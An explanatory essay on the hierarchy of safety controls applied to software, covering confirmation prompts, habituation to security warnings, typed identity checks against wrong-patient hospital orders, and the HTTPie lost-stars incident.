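| ECRI | Force the right action, block the wrong one or automate the task; standardize, double-check and warn; write rules, train people and tell them to be careful | In the middle group |

Hospital software shows how the levels differ in practice. Vincristine, a cancer drug, is given into a vein and can kill a patient if injected into the spine. ECRI recommends prescribing software that doesn't let doctors change the route. This belongs at the top of the ranking because a doctor can't order the drug by the wrong route. An alert that makes a nurse enter a reason for taking a paralyzing drug from the cabinet resembles an effortful confirmation. It ranks lower because the nurse can still enter a reason and take the wrong drug.

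The military standard's distinction between alarms and signs suggests a similar one among prompts. A prompt that appears before every deletion is like a sign, because it looks the same whether or not anything is wrong. A bank's prompt about a payment ten times the usual size is closer to an alarm, because the software has detected something unusual.

### Why warnings rank low

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), the previous edition of the machinery standard, puts protections built into a machine ahead of guards and instructions because they are likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail or people can bypass them, and people may not follow instructions. NIOSH similarly prefers the top three levels of its hierarchy of controls because they work "without significant human interaction".

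Laughery and Wogalter (2020), in *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*, describe how a warning can fail. People may not see or hear it, they may not understand it, or they may understand it and carry on. Dividing this up a little further gives five steps: a person has to notice the warning, read it, understand it, believe it and obey it. If 90% of people get through each step, having got through the one before, the share who end up protected is

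0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

A warning that works well at every step still fails to protect about four people in ten. To protect 90% of people, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

One weak step greatly reduces the share of people who get through all five. If only half of the people who notice a prompt read it, that share falls to 33%, and wording that every reader understands raises it only to 36%. These percentages are invented, and a dialog box has an advantage over a label on a machine because people can't continue without answering it. But even if everybody notices the box, the other four steps at 90% each leave 66%. And a prompt that passes all five steps still won't prevent a mistake like the one about the contracts folder unless it gives the person new information.

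If a hazard is eliminated, safety doesn't depend on any of these steps. The Department of Defense has a probability level called "Eliminated" for accidents that can no longer happen, and specifies that training and warnings can never move a hazard into it. For the most serious hazards, it also advises against relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. Its most serious category includes financial losses of $10 million or more, so a hazard to a military database could qualify even if no one is in physical danger.

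American product liability law follows similar reasoning. According to a legal summary quoted in In Compliance Magazine's *Navigating the “Safety Hierarchy”*, the law requires a safer design, where one is reasonable, instead of a warning that leaves significant risk. A Massachusetts court put the burden on the designer or manufacturer rather than the user, much as Tesler wanted developers to handle the complexity of undo.

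### One database, six protections

Suppose an engineer wants to delete a test copy of her company's order database but is connected to the production database, which the company's website uses. The company could protect the production database in at least six ways.

| Protection | Nearest level | What happens to her command | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software has no command to delete a production database | Elimination | She can't give it | She deletes the disk that holds the database instead |
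| Her account lacks the right to delete it | Barrier | The system refuses | She borrows a colleague's log-in |
| The service keeps deleted data for 30 days | Design change that reduces severity | The website stops, but she can restore the data | Nobody restores the data in time, or the outage itself is costly |
| The system checks for live users | Engineered feature that interrupts the accident | The system refuses while anyone is connected | The check misses a program that connects once a month |
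| A prompt names the database | Warning | It waits for her answer | She confirms without noticing the name |
| The company trains staff to check their connection | Administrative control | It runs unless she remembers to check | She is tired or in a hurry |

Software safeguards fit the published levels of the hierarchy of controls only loosely. For example, NIOSH counts limiting access to dangerous machinery as an administrative control. But a rule against entering a room works only if people obey it, while an account without permission to delete a database blocks the deletion even if the user attempts it.

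The first, second and fourth protections also work whatever the engineer believes. A prompt relies on her understanding of what she is doing, whereas the check for live users compares the command with the facts. Software could protect the contracts folder in a similar way by blocking its deletion until a copy was found in the archive. That would catch a mistake as well as a slip, provided the software was designed to check the relevant fact.

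Removing the command may be too drastic, since companies have to retire old databases and sometimes erase customers' data. Car makers face a comparable problem with front seats that recline almost flat. A seat belt protects a passenger poorly in that position, so nearly all manufacturers print a warning in the owner's manual, but studies have found that most people don't know about the danger. Laughery and Wogalter discuss a seat that can't recline so far and a device that keeps anyone from driving while the seat is down. The device still lets a tired driver park and lie back. The check for live users likewise still lets engineers delete databases that nobody is using.

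People who never needed permission to delete databases can lose it with little disruption to their work. But the few engineers who keep it delete databases regularly and probably make most of the slips, so the company needs at least one of the other protections for them.

Laughery and Wogalter recommend combining levels, as does ECRI. A power station, for example, can have a fence and a sign on the fence. But each extra prompt takes time from every user. In the earlier example, a prompt before an irreversible action was justified if an error would lose the user at least about 11 minutes. If a design change first prevents nine-tenths of the errors, that threshold rises to nearly two hours. A better design can therefore turn a worthwhile prompt into a nuisance, though this is unlikely for a production database, where the loss would far exceed two hours.

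### Where undo belongs

Undo fits awkwardly into the hierarchy because it limits the damage from deleting the wrong database but doesn't prevent the deletion. Jensen, in *Hierarchies of Hazard Control*, argues that recovery still belongs in the ranking because risk includes the severity of harm as well as its probability. He sorts nine strategies into three priority groups. "Expedite recovery", which covers fire extinguishers and first aid, is in the lowest group with warnings and training because all of these depend on people performing well. By that reasoning, undo would rank no higher than a confirmation prompt.

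This seems right for an "Undo" link that disappears after ten seconds, but too harsh for a service that automatically keeps deleted data for 30 days. The data survive whether or not the engineer is paying attention, so this safeguard is closer to the military standard's second level, a design change that makes accidents less severe. Somebody still has to notice the loss, but it needn't be the engineer, and customers would no doubt complain within minutes if the website stopped working. Undo therefore deserves a higher place the longer the software keeps the old state and the less the person who made the error has to do.

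Keeping data after deletion also means that the everyday command only hides the database, and the service destroys the data later, when it purges old data. In that sense the designers have substituted a safer command for a dangerous one. NIOSH advises comparing the risks of any substitute with those of the original. The risk here is that private data remain on a disk after their owner thinks they are gone. Laughery and Wogalter describe a similar trade-off with hair spray. The US banned chlorofluorocarbons in hair spray because they damaged the ozone layer, but the change made the spray more hazardous to the person using it.

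### How far to trust the order

Ralph Barnett, an early proponent of the hierarchy, wrote in 1985 that it was "born out of consensus, not research". According to In Compliance Magazine, he pointed out that cars and aircraft have hundreds of hazards that nobody can remove or guard against, and that hundreds of warnings would be useless. Designers also can't use the hierarchy to decide when a guard or a warning is good enough, according to the magazine. A model of costs is at least meant to answer that question, although its inputs are often guesses.

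Some evidence supports the broad order. In *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 attempts to reduce workplace injuries. Engineering controls prevented more injuries than other approaches, particularly when nobody had to decide whether to use them. Safety training alone did little. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and the searches ended in 2015. The review supports putting design above training, but it concerns physical injuries and can't show how much better a check for live users is than a prompt.

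Jensen doubts that a strict order from most to least effective is justified. He keeps elimination first but gives five engineering strategies equal rank, so that designers can choose whichever suits the hazard. This is sensible because a badly chosen barrier can be worse than a good warning. For example, some chain saws had a guard on the tip to stop them from kicking back at the user. The guard made certain cuts impossible, so many people took it off and didn't put it back.

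Hospitals have tested a constraint of this kind in software. A doctor who orders a drug in the wrong patient's record makes much the same error as someone who deletes the wrong folder. Safety experts suspected that having several records open made this error more likely, and a US government guide recommended that software display only one at a time. The suspicion was plausible, since clinicians in a 2013 study reported that they sometimes switched records to handle an interruption and then placed their next order in the wrong one.

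Jason Adelman of Columbia University and colleagues tested the recommendation in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019), a randomized trial at a large health system in New York. They limited 1,669 clinicians to one open record and let another 1,687 open up to four at once. The clinicians placed about 12 million orders in 4,486,631 sessions, each a series of orders for one patient. The researchers counted a session as an error if a clinician placed an order, withdrew it and soon afterwards placed it for a different patient. This method misses errors that nobody noticed.

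| Setting | Error sessions per 100,000, one record allowed | Error sessions per 100,000, up to four allowed | Share of the second group's sessions completed with only one record open |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.7 | 88.0 | 66.2% |
| Emergency department | 157.8 | 161.3 | 34.5% |
| Hospital wards | 185.6 | 185.1 | 53.7% |
| Outpatient clinics | 7.9 | 8.2 | 83.4% |

The limit made no significant difference overall or in any setting. The odds ratio was 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.20, so the data fit anything from a 10% fall in the odds of an error to a 20% rise. The researchers were cautious because clinicians who could open four records usually opened only one (last column), so the limit changed nothing in most sessions. The emergency department was a stronger test, since about two-thirds of the second group's sessions there involved several open records. Error rates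 there were still almost the same, although the result was less precise because there were fewer sessions.

In an interview for Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups?*, Adelman said that errors rose with the number of open records among clinicians who were free to choose how many to open. The link largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for the setting. He suspects that having several records open is mainly a sign of a busy workplace, and that interruptions and the number of patients cause the errors.

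If he is right, the limit addressed the wrong cause, since a clinician with only one record open can still have opened the wrong one. Dyreborg and colleagues found that safety measures worked better when they were based on firm evidence of what caused the accidents. An account that can't delete a database easily meets that standard, because it blocks the harmful act itself. A rule allowing engineers only one open window at a time would be a much more doubtful protection, because that window could still be the wrong one.

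Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* why the government guide dropped the limit. The trial and several non-randomized studies had found no benefit, and clinicians had reported getting around the limit by using colleagues' log-ins or giving orders by word of mouth. Borrowed log-ins would defeat the engineer's restricted account just as easily.

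The revised guide strongly recommends showing the patient's photograph throughout the record. In two large non-randomized studies, wrong-patient orders were significantly less likely when the software displayed one. A photograph doesn't block any action, so it would probably rank low in the hierarchy, but it lets clinicians see that they are in the wrong record while they are still working in it. Software could give the engineer a similar cue by using red for every window connected to the production database.

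## Do people still read a prompt they have seen many times?

Red windows protect the engineer only while she notices the color, and she may stop noticing it if she works in the production database every day. Most of the research on this problem concerns security warnings, which browsers and phones display when a website or an app may be dangerous. People pay less attention to a warning they have seen before, but many still heed one after dozens of repetitions.

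### How repetition weakens attention

The Raskins described a habit, in which a cue such as a dialog box triggers a practiced action such as pressing Enter. Habituation, by contrast, weakens a person's attention to something she sees repeatedly, whether or not she acts on it.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* that a person forms a memory of a warning when she first sees it, and her brain automatically compares later warnings with that memory. She looks less at a warning that matches, relying on what she remembers, but pays attention again when one doesn't match. A break from the warning also helps restore her attention because the memory fades, but one day is too short for it to fade completely.

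A deletion prompt that names the wrong folder differs by only one word from the prompts a user remembers, which may be why the error is so hard to spot.

Researchers have found habituation in every organism they have studied, down to single-celled protozoa. It helps an animal ignore what has proved irrelevant and save energy for what matters. Vance and colleagues describe habituation as involuntary, so telling people to read more carefully probably won't prevent it. Researchers still disagree about its cause in the brain. Nerve cells that have just responded to an image may need time to recover, or the brain may predict what it is about to see and respond mainly to surprises. Recent research suggests a combination of the two.

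### When ignoring a warning is reasonable

People may also ignore a warning because they have learned that it is nearly always wrong. Vance and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by the security researcher Cormac Herley, subtitled "The Rational Rejection of Security Advice by Users", for the point that people sometimes ignore warnings on purpose.

A browser shows a certificate warning when it can't confirm a website's identity. An attacker on the network can cause this, but so can a badly configured server. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) cite earlier work in which a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a false warning. They conclude that clicking through such a warning may be both safe and rational.

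Suppose one certificate warning in 1,000 comes from a real attack, and turning back from a harmless site wastes five minutes. Someone who always turns back wastes 999 × 5 minutes, or about 83 hours, for each attack she avoids. She is better off clicking through every time unless an attack would do her more harm than losing those 83 hours.

Suppose two people each see 1,000 of these warnings, only one of which signals a real attack. Ana reads every warning, decides it is probably false and continues. Ben stopped looking long ago and clicks through out of habit. Both click through every warning and fall victim to the attack, so a record of their clicks can't show who was paying attention.

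Ana and Ben would behave differently from each other if a warning gave them a reason to stop. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) points out that banks and other sites with good security are unlikely to set up their servers badly, so a warning on a bank's site deserves more concern. If one in 20 of those warnings were real, turning back would waste only 95 minutes for each attack avoided. Ana would probably turn back, but Ben wouldn't notice that the warning was about his bank.

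The two explanations also call for different remedies. A new design might make Ben look at the warning, but it would only slow Ana down, since she would read it and make the same decision. To change Ana's behavior, the browser has to show fewer false alarms. That would help Ben too, because he would see the warning less often.

### Five days in a brain scanner

Most early studies inferred habituation from what people clicked, which doesn't distinguish Ana from Ben. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) looked for it directly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with later showings. It fell less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their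 appearance each time. The same team's *From Warning to Wallpaper* (2016) describes an fMRI experiment with 25 people and a separate mouse-tracking experiment with 80, which used mouse movements on people's own computers as a sign of attention.

Those fMRI experiments took place in a single session, so they couldn't show whether attention recovers overnight. In the first of their two 2018 experiments, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people aged 19 to 29 and tracked their eyes at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each day, participants saw 20 warnings four times each in a fixed design and another 20 four times each in changing designs. The changes were a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom. Participants rated how severe each warning was. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, some new each day, to distinguish habituation from tiredness.

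Both measures showed habituation within each session and across the week. People's eyes paused on a warning an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.35 times on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced the number of pauses by about a quarter of a pause, so people made about 0.76 fewer pauses at the fourth showing than at the first. By a rough estimate, they regained 0.37 pauses overnight, about half of the day's loss, so they started each day with slightly fewer pauses than the day before.

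With the changing designs, the number of pauses fell about a third more slowly during a session. But participants recovered no more overnight than with the fixed design, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

The experiment was very unlike ordinary work, since people lay in a scanner, looked at 160 warnings a day and had nothing to lose by ignoring them. Habituation was far from complete. Each warning stayed on the screen for three seconds, and even on the fifth day participants looked directly at it for more than two of those seconds. The rating task may have kept them looking, but the result suggests that it is too strong to say people stop reading. The experiment also can't show whether a person who looks a little less makes worse decisions.

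### Three weeks on people's own phones

The second experiment did measure decisions. Vance and colleagues built an app store that students used on their own Android phones every weekday for three weeks. Each day the students had to choose three of ten little-known apps to install and rank. Whenever a student clicked to download an app, a box listed the permissions it requested.

The researchers told the students never to install an app that asked for any of four permissions:

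- to charge purchases to their credit card
- to delete their photos
- to record audio at any time
- to sell their web-browsing data

The students had to pass a quiz on this list before they started. They also believed that the store had nothing to do with the researchers, who said they couldn't vouch for its apps.

The results cover the 102 of 134 students who took part for at least seven days. These students saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, about 37% of which included a forbidden permission. For 55 students, the warning always looked the same apart from the permissions. The other 47 saw 16 designs, half of them animated, in sets of four that changed every four days.

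| Share of forbidden apps that students rejected | At the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed design | 87% | 55% |
| Changing design | 87% | 76% |

In the study's statistical model, each additional warning cut the odds that a student would reject a forbidden app by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. The effect is small from one day to the next but adds up over 70 warnings. After a break of a day or more, the odds of rejecting a forbidden app roughly doubled, though this estimate is imprecise.

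The students still remembered the rule. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6 out of 7 on average, against 2 for the harmless ones. They may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but to do that they had to know which permissions were forbidden.

Installing a forbidden app did students no harm, so they could have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true of both groups, yet the group with the changing design went on rejecting most forbidden apps. This is a good argument about the gap between the groups, because students who had reasoned, like Ana, that they could ignore the warnings should do so whatever color the box is. But it doesn't explain the 11-point fall in the group that saw the changing design. Those students may have become used to the designs, decided that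 the warnings didn't matter, or grown tired of looking for a replacement app after each rejection.

The experiment has other limits. The participants were students, with an average age of 22, working for course credit and up to $40. Their task was assigned, and the researchers had warned them that they could lose the credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. The four forbidden permissions were invented, and real ones are rarely so plainly alarming. Results also varied a great deal between people, and the design, the number of warnings and the breaks together explained only about a tenth of the variation. Three weeks is too short to show whether a changing design still helps after a year, when people have seen all 16 versions many times.

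### Millions of warnings in ordinary browsing

Akhawe and Felt tested whether people had learned to ignore browser warnings by counting how often they clicked through to the site. The data covered 25.4 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed in May and June 2013 to people who had agreed to share usage data.

| Type of warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome | False alarms |
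|---|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% | Very rare |
| The site may be trying to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% | Very rare |
| The browser can't verify the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% | Common |

For five of the six kinds of warning, people turned back most of the time. They did much better than participants in earlier laboratory studies, 55% to 80% of whom clicked through a similar version of Firefox's certificate warning. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. This is a reason to give more weight to how people behave at home than to how they behave in a scanner.

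People clicked through most often where false alarms were common, but habituation could produce the same pattern, because Chrome users also saw certificate warnings much more often than the other kinds. Akhawe and Felt also measured how long Chrome users took to decide. Of those who clicked through a certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. People also clicked through the most common type of certificate error fastest and most often. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, though some of these people may have had a good reason to decide quickly, because they recognized a site that always triggers the warning.

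Linux users clicked through Firefox's warnings about malicious software more than twice as often as Windows users did, which makes some sense because such software is less common on Linux. But they also clicked through 34.8% of the warnings about sites that steal passwords, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Linux gives no protection against those sites, so a correct estimate of the risk can't explain the difference, though overconfidence might.

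Some people were evidently thinking about the warning as they clicked through it. Firefox offered to store their decision permanently, and about a fifth of those who reached this option turned it off, presumably because they still had doubts about the site.

Storing users' decisions also affects clickthrough rates. Akhawe and Felt imagine a woman who encounters certificate errors on two sites. She turns back from one and visits the other nine times. Firefox warns her once about each site, so she clicks through 50% of its warnings. Chrome at the time warned on every visit, so she clicks through 90% of its warnings for the same two decisions. Chrome's 70.2% clickthrough rate is therefore partly a result of its repeated warnings.

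Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning in 2014. The new version had a bright blue button for turning back, and people had to click "Advanced" to see the link to continue. In a month-long experiment, Felt and colleagues found that people turned back from 30.9% of the old warnings and 58.3% of the new ones. After the release, ordinary users turned back from 62% of warnings, up from 37%, and a few months later the rate was still 61%. Novelty should have worn off by then, but most users saw no more than one such warning a month, so they had little chance to get used to the design.

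This improvement came mostly from making the safe choice easier to see and take, both for people who understood the danger and for people who didn't. It doesn't mean that more people read the warning. New wording in the old design made almost no difference, with people turning back from 32.1% of warnings. In a separate survey, respondents who saw the new wording were asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email or might put malicious software on their computer. Only 49.2% chose the right answer, about what guessing would produce, compared with 37.7% for the old wording.

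More recently, Google has focused on keeping warnings rare. In October 2026, Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening a public website over an unencrypted connection, which an attacker could read or alter. Before that, it only labeled such sites "Not Secure". DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026) that people can overlook the label, and that it appears only after their data has been exposed. Nobody can undo that exposure, so there is a strong case for asking first.

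Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) explain in *HTTPS by default* that Chrome asks before loading an unencrypted page only if the person hasn't visited the site recently. Asking every time could have interrupted people on about one page visit in 50. According to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome’s “Ask-before-HTTP” warning*, the browser stores each decision for 15 days and renews it at every visit, so someone who uses a site regularly may see the prompt only once. Weinberger and Felt (2016) argued in *A Week to Remember* that repeating a warning to someone who thinks it is false undermines trust in the browser without making anyone safer.

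In a trial of the new prompt, the typical user saw it less than once a week, and 95% of users saw it fewer than three times a week. The students in the app experiment saw about 24 prompts in a working week. The trial shows that Google can keep the prompt rare, but not how well it works, because Thompson and colleagues don't report how many people turned back.

### From dangerous websites to one's own commands

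The app experiment is the closest of these studies to an ordinary confirmation prompt. The box appeared whenever students clicked to download something, and they had to notice a few wrong words in a familiar layout, much as the woman with the contracts had to notice the wrong folder name. But the students knew which words to look for, and more than a third of the boxes contained them. Someone who deletes the wrong folder once in 100 times has much less reason to check. So people who often see a deletion prompt probably catch mistakes at a lower rate than the students' 55% after three weeks, even if they care more about their own files than the students did about an app they were testing. When Bravo-Lillo and colleagues changed the text of a message that people had just seen many times in quick succession, only 14% noticed immediately.

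With the figures from the earlier example, a prompt that catches 55% of errors is worth showing before an irreversible action if an error would waste more than about six minutes. If the prompt catches only 10%, the threshold rises to about 33 minutes. Habituation therefore weakens the case most for prompts that guard against small losses, which are also the ones people see most often.

Changing the design might also help with deletion prompts, since it helped students who answered a box as part of a routine. But a jiggling box would soon irritate someone who deletes files all day, and it draws attention to the box rather than to the folder's name. Making the name stand out would draw attention to the part of the prompt that shows the mistake.

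Chrome's most successful change, making the safe choice more prominent, is much harder to apply to a person's own commands. Turning back from a suspicious site is nearly always safe, so a browser can steer everybody the same way. With deletions, "Cancel" is usually the wrong choice. In the earlier example of 10,000 deletions, 100 of them mistaken, a design that led people to cancel 62% of the time without reading would stop 62 mistakes but also 6,138 deletions that people wanted, and they would soon learn to click the other button.

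Browser warnings can draw on information that users lack, such as a list of known malicious sites. Most confirmation prompts only repeat the command the person has just given, so people have less reason to read them. A bank's prompt about an unusually large payment is an exception.

Software cannot keep deletion prompts rare by storing old answers, because someone's decision to delete one folder doesn't show whether she has selected the right one the next time. Chrome can store her decision that a website is safe with little risk, since she will probably think the same next week. Designers can reduce the number of prompts only by deciding which actions need one, and that becomes harder when an agent requests approval for dozens of different commands in an hour.

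## Does a harder confirmation catch more errors?

The best evidence on harder prompts comes from hospitals, where doctors sometimes order a drug or test in the wrong patient's record. Researchers have compared the number of errors when doctors confirm with one click and when they have to type.

### Counting the orders that doctors take back

Clinicians rarely report these errors. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, voluntary reports suggested about nine wrong-patient orders a year at an average hospital. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) developed the "retract-and-reorder" measure in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* to find unreported errors. The measure, which the trial of open records later used, identifies orders that a clinician withdraws within ten minutes and places for a different patient within the next ten.

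The researchers checked 223 of these events and found that 170 (76%) were real wrong-patient orders. In one year the search found 5,246 at four hospitals, or 58 per 100,000 orders. About one clinician in six had placed at least one.

Phone interviews soon after the errors gave some idea of the causes. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, report that interruptions accounted for 80.6% of the wrong-patient orders. Clicking the neighboring name in a list, once thought to be the main cause, accounted for only 10.6%.

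### One click against a few seconds of typing

From December 2010 to June 2011, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians at the four hospitals to one of three groups. Clinicians in the first group saw a box with the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to confirm the patient's identity. Those in the second group had to enter the patient's initials, sex and age before they could open the order screen. The third group had no check. The trial covered 901,776 ordering sessions.

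The single click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), while typing reduced them by 41% (29% to 50%). Typing was clearly more effective. The click probably helped, but its effect may have been tiny.

Both checks may have prevented a larger share of the real errors than these figures suggest. Of every 100 events the search flags, about 76 are real errors. If typing removed 41 events and all 41 were real errors, then real errors fell from 76 to 35, or by 54%. On the same assumption, the reduction for the click would be 21%.

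The typing check probably worked better because it asked which patient the order was for instead of "Are you sure?". The answer changes from patient to patient, so clinicians can't learn a single keystroke for it. But they may still be able to copy the answer from the screen. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* describes a similar check at a hospital in the Bronx, which asked for the patient's initials and year of birth and blocked the order after repeated wrong entries. The top of the open record stayed visible behind the dialog box. A clinician who copied the details from there would pass the check even in the wrong patient's record, just as a GitHub user can copy a repository's name from the prompt.

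Even so, wrong-patient orders in that department fell 35%, from 6.125 a week to 4, over the eight weeks after the check began in November 2015. That is about 32 errors, compared with 49 at the old rate. With such small numbers and no control group, chance could explain a good part of the drop. The department's share of all such errors in the health system also fell, from 37% to 19%, so the drop wasn't simply part of a system-wide decline.

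Some of the clinicians said they realized they were in the wrong record before typing anything. If that is common, the pause may matter as much as the typing.

### After two years

Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, tested a pause that required no typing in five New York emergency departments. A box asked clinicians to confirm the patient's identity at the start of each ordering session, and they couldn't dismiss it for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders immediately fell by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. Two years later the rate was still 24.8% lower than before the change.

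The effect lasted surprisingly long. The students in the app-store experiment became much less careful within three weeks, and these clinicians saw the box every working day. But they had real patients to protect, and the delay stopped them from clicking at once. Staff turnover may have helped too. The Hospitalist reports that resident physicians, who are still in training, placed 51% of the orders. Some would have finished and left within two years, and their replacements would have arrived without the habit of dismissing the box.

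Green and colleagues didn't assign departments at random, so other changes over two years could have raised or lowered the error rate. The typing check hasn't had an equally long test, since Adelman's trial lasted about seven months.

### Errors the measure misses

The retract-and-reorder search misses every mistaken order that nobody withdrew, and those are the ones that can harm patients. It also misses mistaken orders that someone other than the person who placed them withdrew. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) describes a study in which pharmacists cancelled nearly half of the mistaken medication orders.

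Spector and colleagues, who include developers of the measure, accept that it can't count errors that reach patients. They argue that near misses have the same causes and are up to 100 times as common, which gives researchers enough events for a trial. The argument is reasonable for how errors are made, but an error is counted only if the doctor notices it. Typing a patient's initials could make a doctor more confident that she is in the right record, so that she stops glancing back at the name. She would then withdraw fewer orders, and the measure would show an improvement even if she made as many errors as before. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the trial can't rule it out.

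The measure may also understate the prompts' benefit. In Green's study, clinicians backed out of about one ordering session in 200 because they had selected the wrong patient. That is roughly six cancelled sessions for every retract-and-reorder event prevented. Some of these clinicians would have noticed the mistake before ordering anything, even without the prompt. Others might have placed an order that nobody withdrew, which the measure would not count.

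An identity check, such as typing the patient's initials, can't catch a wrong dose or other ordering errors, which are far more common than wrong-patient orders. During 2018, clinicians in one large health system withdrew 385,965 orders within 30 minutes of placing them. They then re-entered about 3% of these for a different patient and 29% for the same patient with a detail such as the dose changed.

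### Making people handle the words

Experiments show the effect of the extra effort more directly. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues paid people online to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. At first only the "Yes" button worked, and a line of text counted the dialogs they had dismissed. After about two and a half minutes, that line changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early.

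| How the dialog drew attention to the line | Pressed "No" at the first opportunity |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 14% |
| High-contrast yellow and black text | 15% |
| An animated highlight and a five-second wait | 59% |
| Moving the mouse across the line | 58% |
| Retyping the line | 73% |

Strong colors had almost no effect once people were used to them. The other three designs, which held people back from pressing "Yes", all worked far better. But the difference may be exaggerated, because people annoyed by the extra work had more reason to try the "No" button as soon as it became active.

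The 27% who failed in the last row pressed "Yes" after having to retype a sentence that told them to press "No". A few may have wanted to continue (one participant said the task was fun), but others probably copied the letters without taking in the sentence.

Another experiment in the same paper separated noticing a problem from acting on it. People who thought they were reviewing online games saw what looked like a Windows box asking to install software from "Miicr0s0ft". With a plain box, 61% installed it, compared with 32% of those who had to retype the publisher's name. Yet 23 of the 31 people who retyped the name and installed the software could later pick out the odd spelling from a list, so they had evidently seen it and gone ahead anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said their antivirus software made it safe, and retyping the name didn't change that belief.

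In a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied the number of repetitions. They concluded that the two designs that made people interact with the text appeared to resist habituation. In *Replication* (2019), Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated the test for plain text and for moving the mouse across the line.

| Pressed "No" at the first opportunity | After 1 dialog | After 20 dialogs |
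|---|---|---|
| Plain text, 2014 | 47% | 21% |
| Mouse movement, 2014 | 58% | 55% |
| Plain text, 2019 | 28% | 15% |
| Mouse movement, 2019 | 55% | 37% |

In the repeat, the mouse movement became much less effective, so "resistant" was too strong a word. After 20 dialogs it still worked more than twice as well as plain text. People also get faster at it with practice. In the 2013 experiment, the median time fell from 37 seconds on the first attempt to under five seconds.

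These people had nothing to lose by missing the instruction, so Busse and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people could earn a bonus of up to 50 cents but lost all of it if they accepted a message from an unknown sender. The bonus reduced the share of wrong answers by 12 to 14 percentage points. Evidently, even a small stake makes people read more carefully.

### How HTTPie lost 54,000 stars

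People can have a lot at stake without realizing it when the prompt appears. HTTPie is a free program for sending requests to web services, and by 2022 about 54,000 GitHub users had "starred" it, which marks a project as a favorite. Its creator, Jakub Roztocil, erased all of those stars by making the repository private, as he explains in HTTPie's *How we lost 54k GitHub stars*.

Roztocil had meant to hide an empty introductory page belonging to the HTTPie organization, having just hidden a similar page on his personal account. GitHub keeps a personal account's page in a repository named after the account, but it keeps an organization's page in one called ".github". He didn't realize the names differed, and opened "httpie/cli", which held the program itself.

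GitHub displayed a confirmation prompt that labeled the action potentially destructive and read, "You will permanently lose all stars and watchers of this repository." Roztocil already knew that making a repository private had this effect and didn't mind, because he thought he was in a repository with no stars. The prompt was accurate, but it looked the same for an empty repository as for one with 54,000 stars. GitHub then took half an hour to delete the stars and gave him no way to stop it.

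Roztocil quotes the warning but doesn't mention having to type the repository's name. Whether typing it would have stopped him depends on where he got the name. If he had copied "httpie/cli" from the screen on what he calls auto-pilot, he might well have deleted the stars anyway, like the people who retyped an instruction and then disobeyed it. If GitHub had made him enter the name from memory, as molly-guard does, he would probably have typed a different name, because he was thinking of another repository.

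He suggests the simpler remedy of showing how much the person is about to lose. A warning that 55,000 people would lose their connection to the project would have contradicted his belief that the repository was empty. He also wants no warning when there is nothing to lose, so that people don't get used to dismissing warnings. GitHub improved the dialog shortly after he published his account but never restored the stars.

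### Hours of work per error avoided

Green and colleagues estimated that their delayed box took up 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each retract-and-reorder event it prevented. Clinicians looked at it for an average of 4.2 seconds each time, so they had to answer it nearly 1,300 times to prevent one event. NEJM Journal Watch puts the burden at 2.1 minutes per shift, so the box prevents one event about every 43 shifts.

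A similar estimate is possible for the typing check. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) reports 3,281,544 orders in Adelman's trial, or about 3.6 per session. If 58 in every 100,000 orders are for the wrong patient, then 100,000 sessions contain about 211 such orders, and typing prevents 41% of them, or 87. The Bronx study puts the typing time in Adelman's trial at 6.6 seconds per session, so typing adds 183 hours per 100,000 sessions.

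183 hours ÷ 87 orders ≈ 2.1 hours per wrong-patient order prevented

The table assumes that the one-click check took two seconds.

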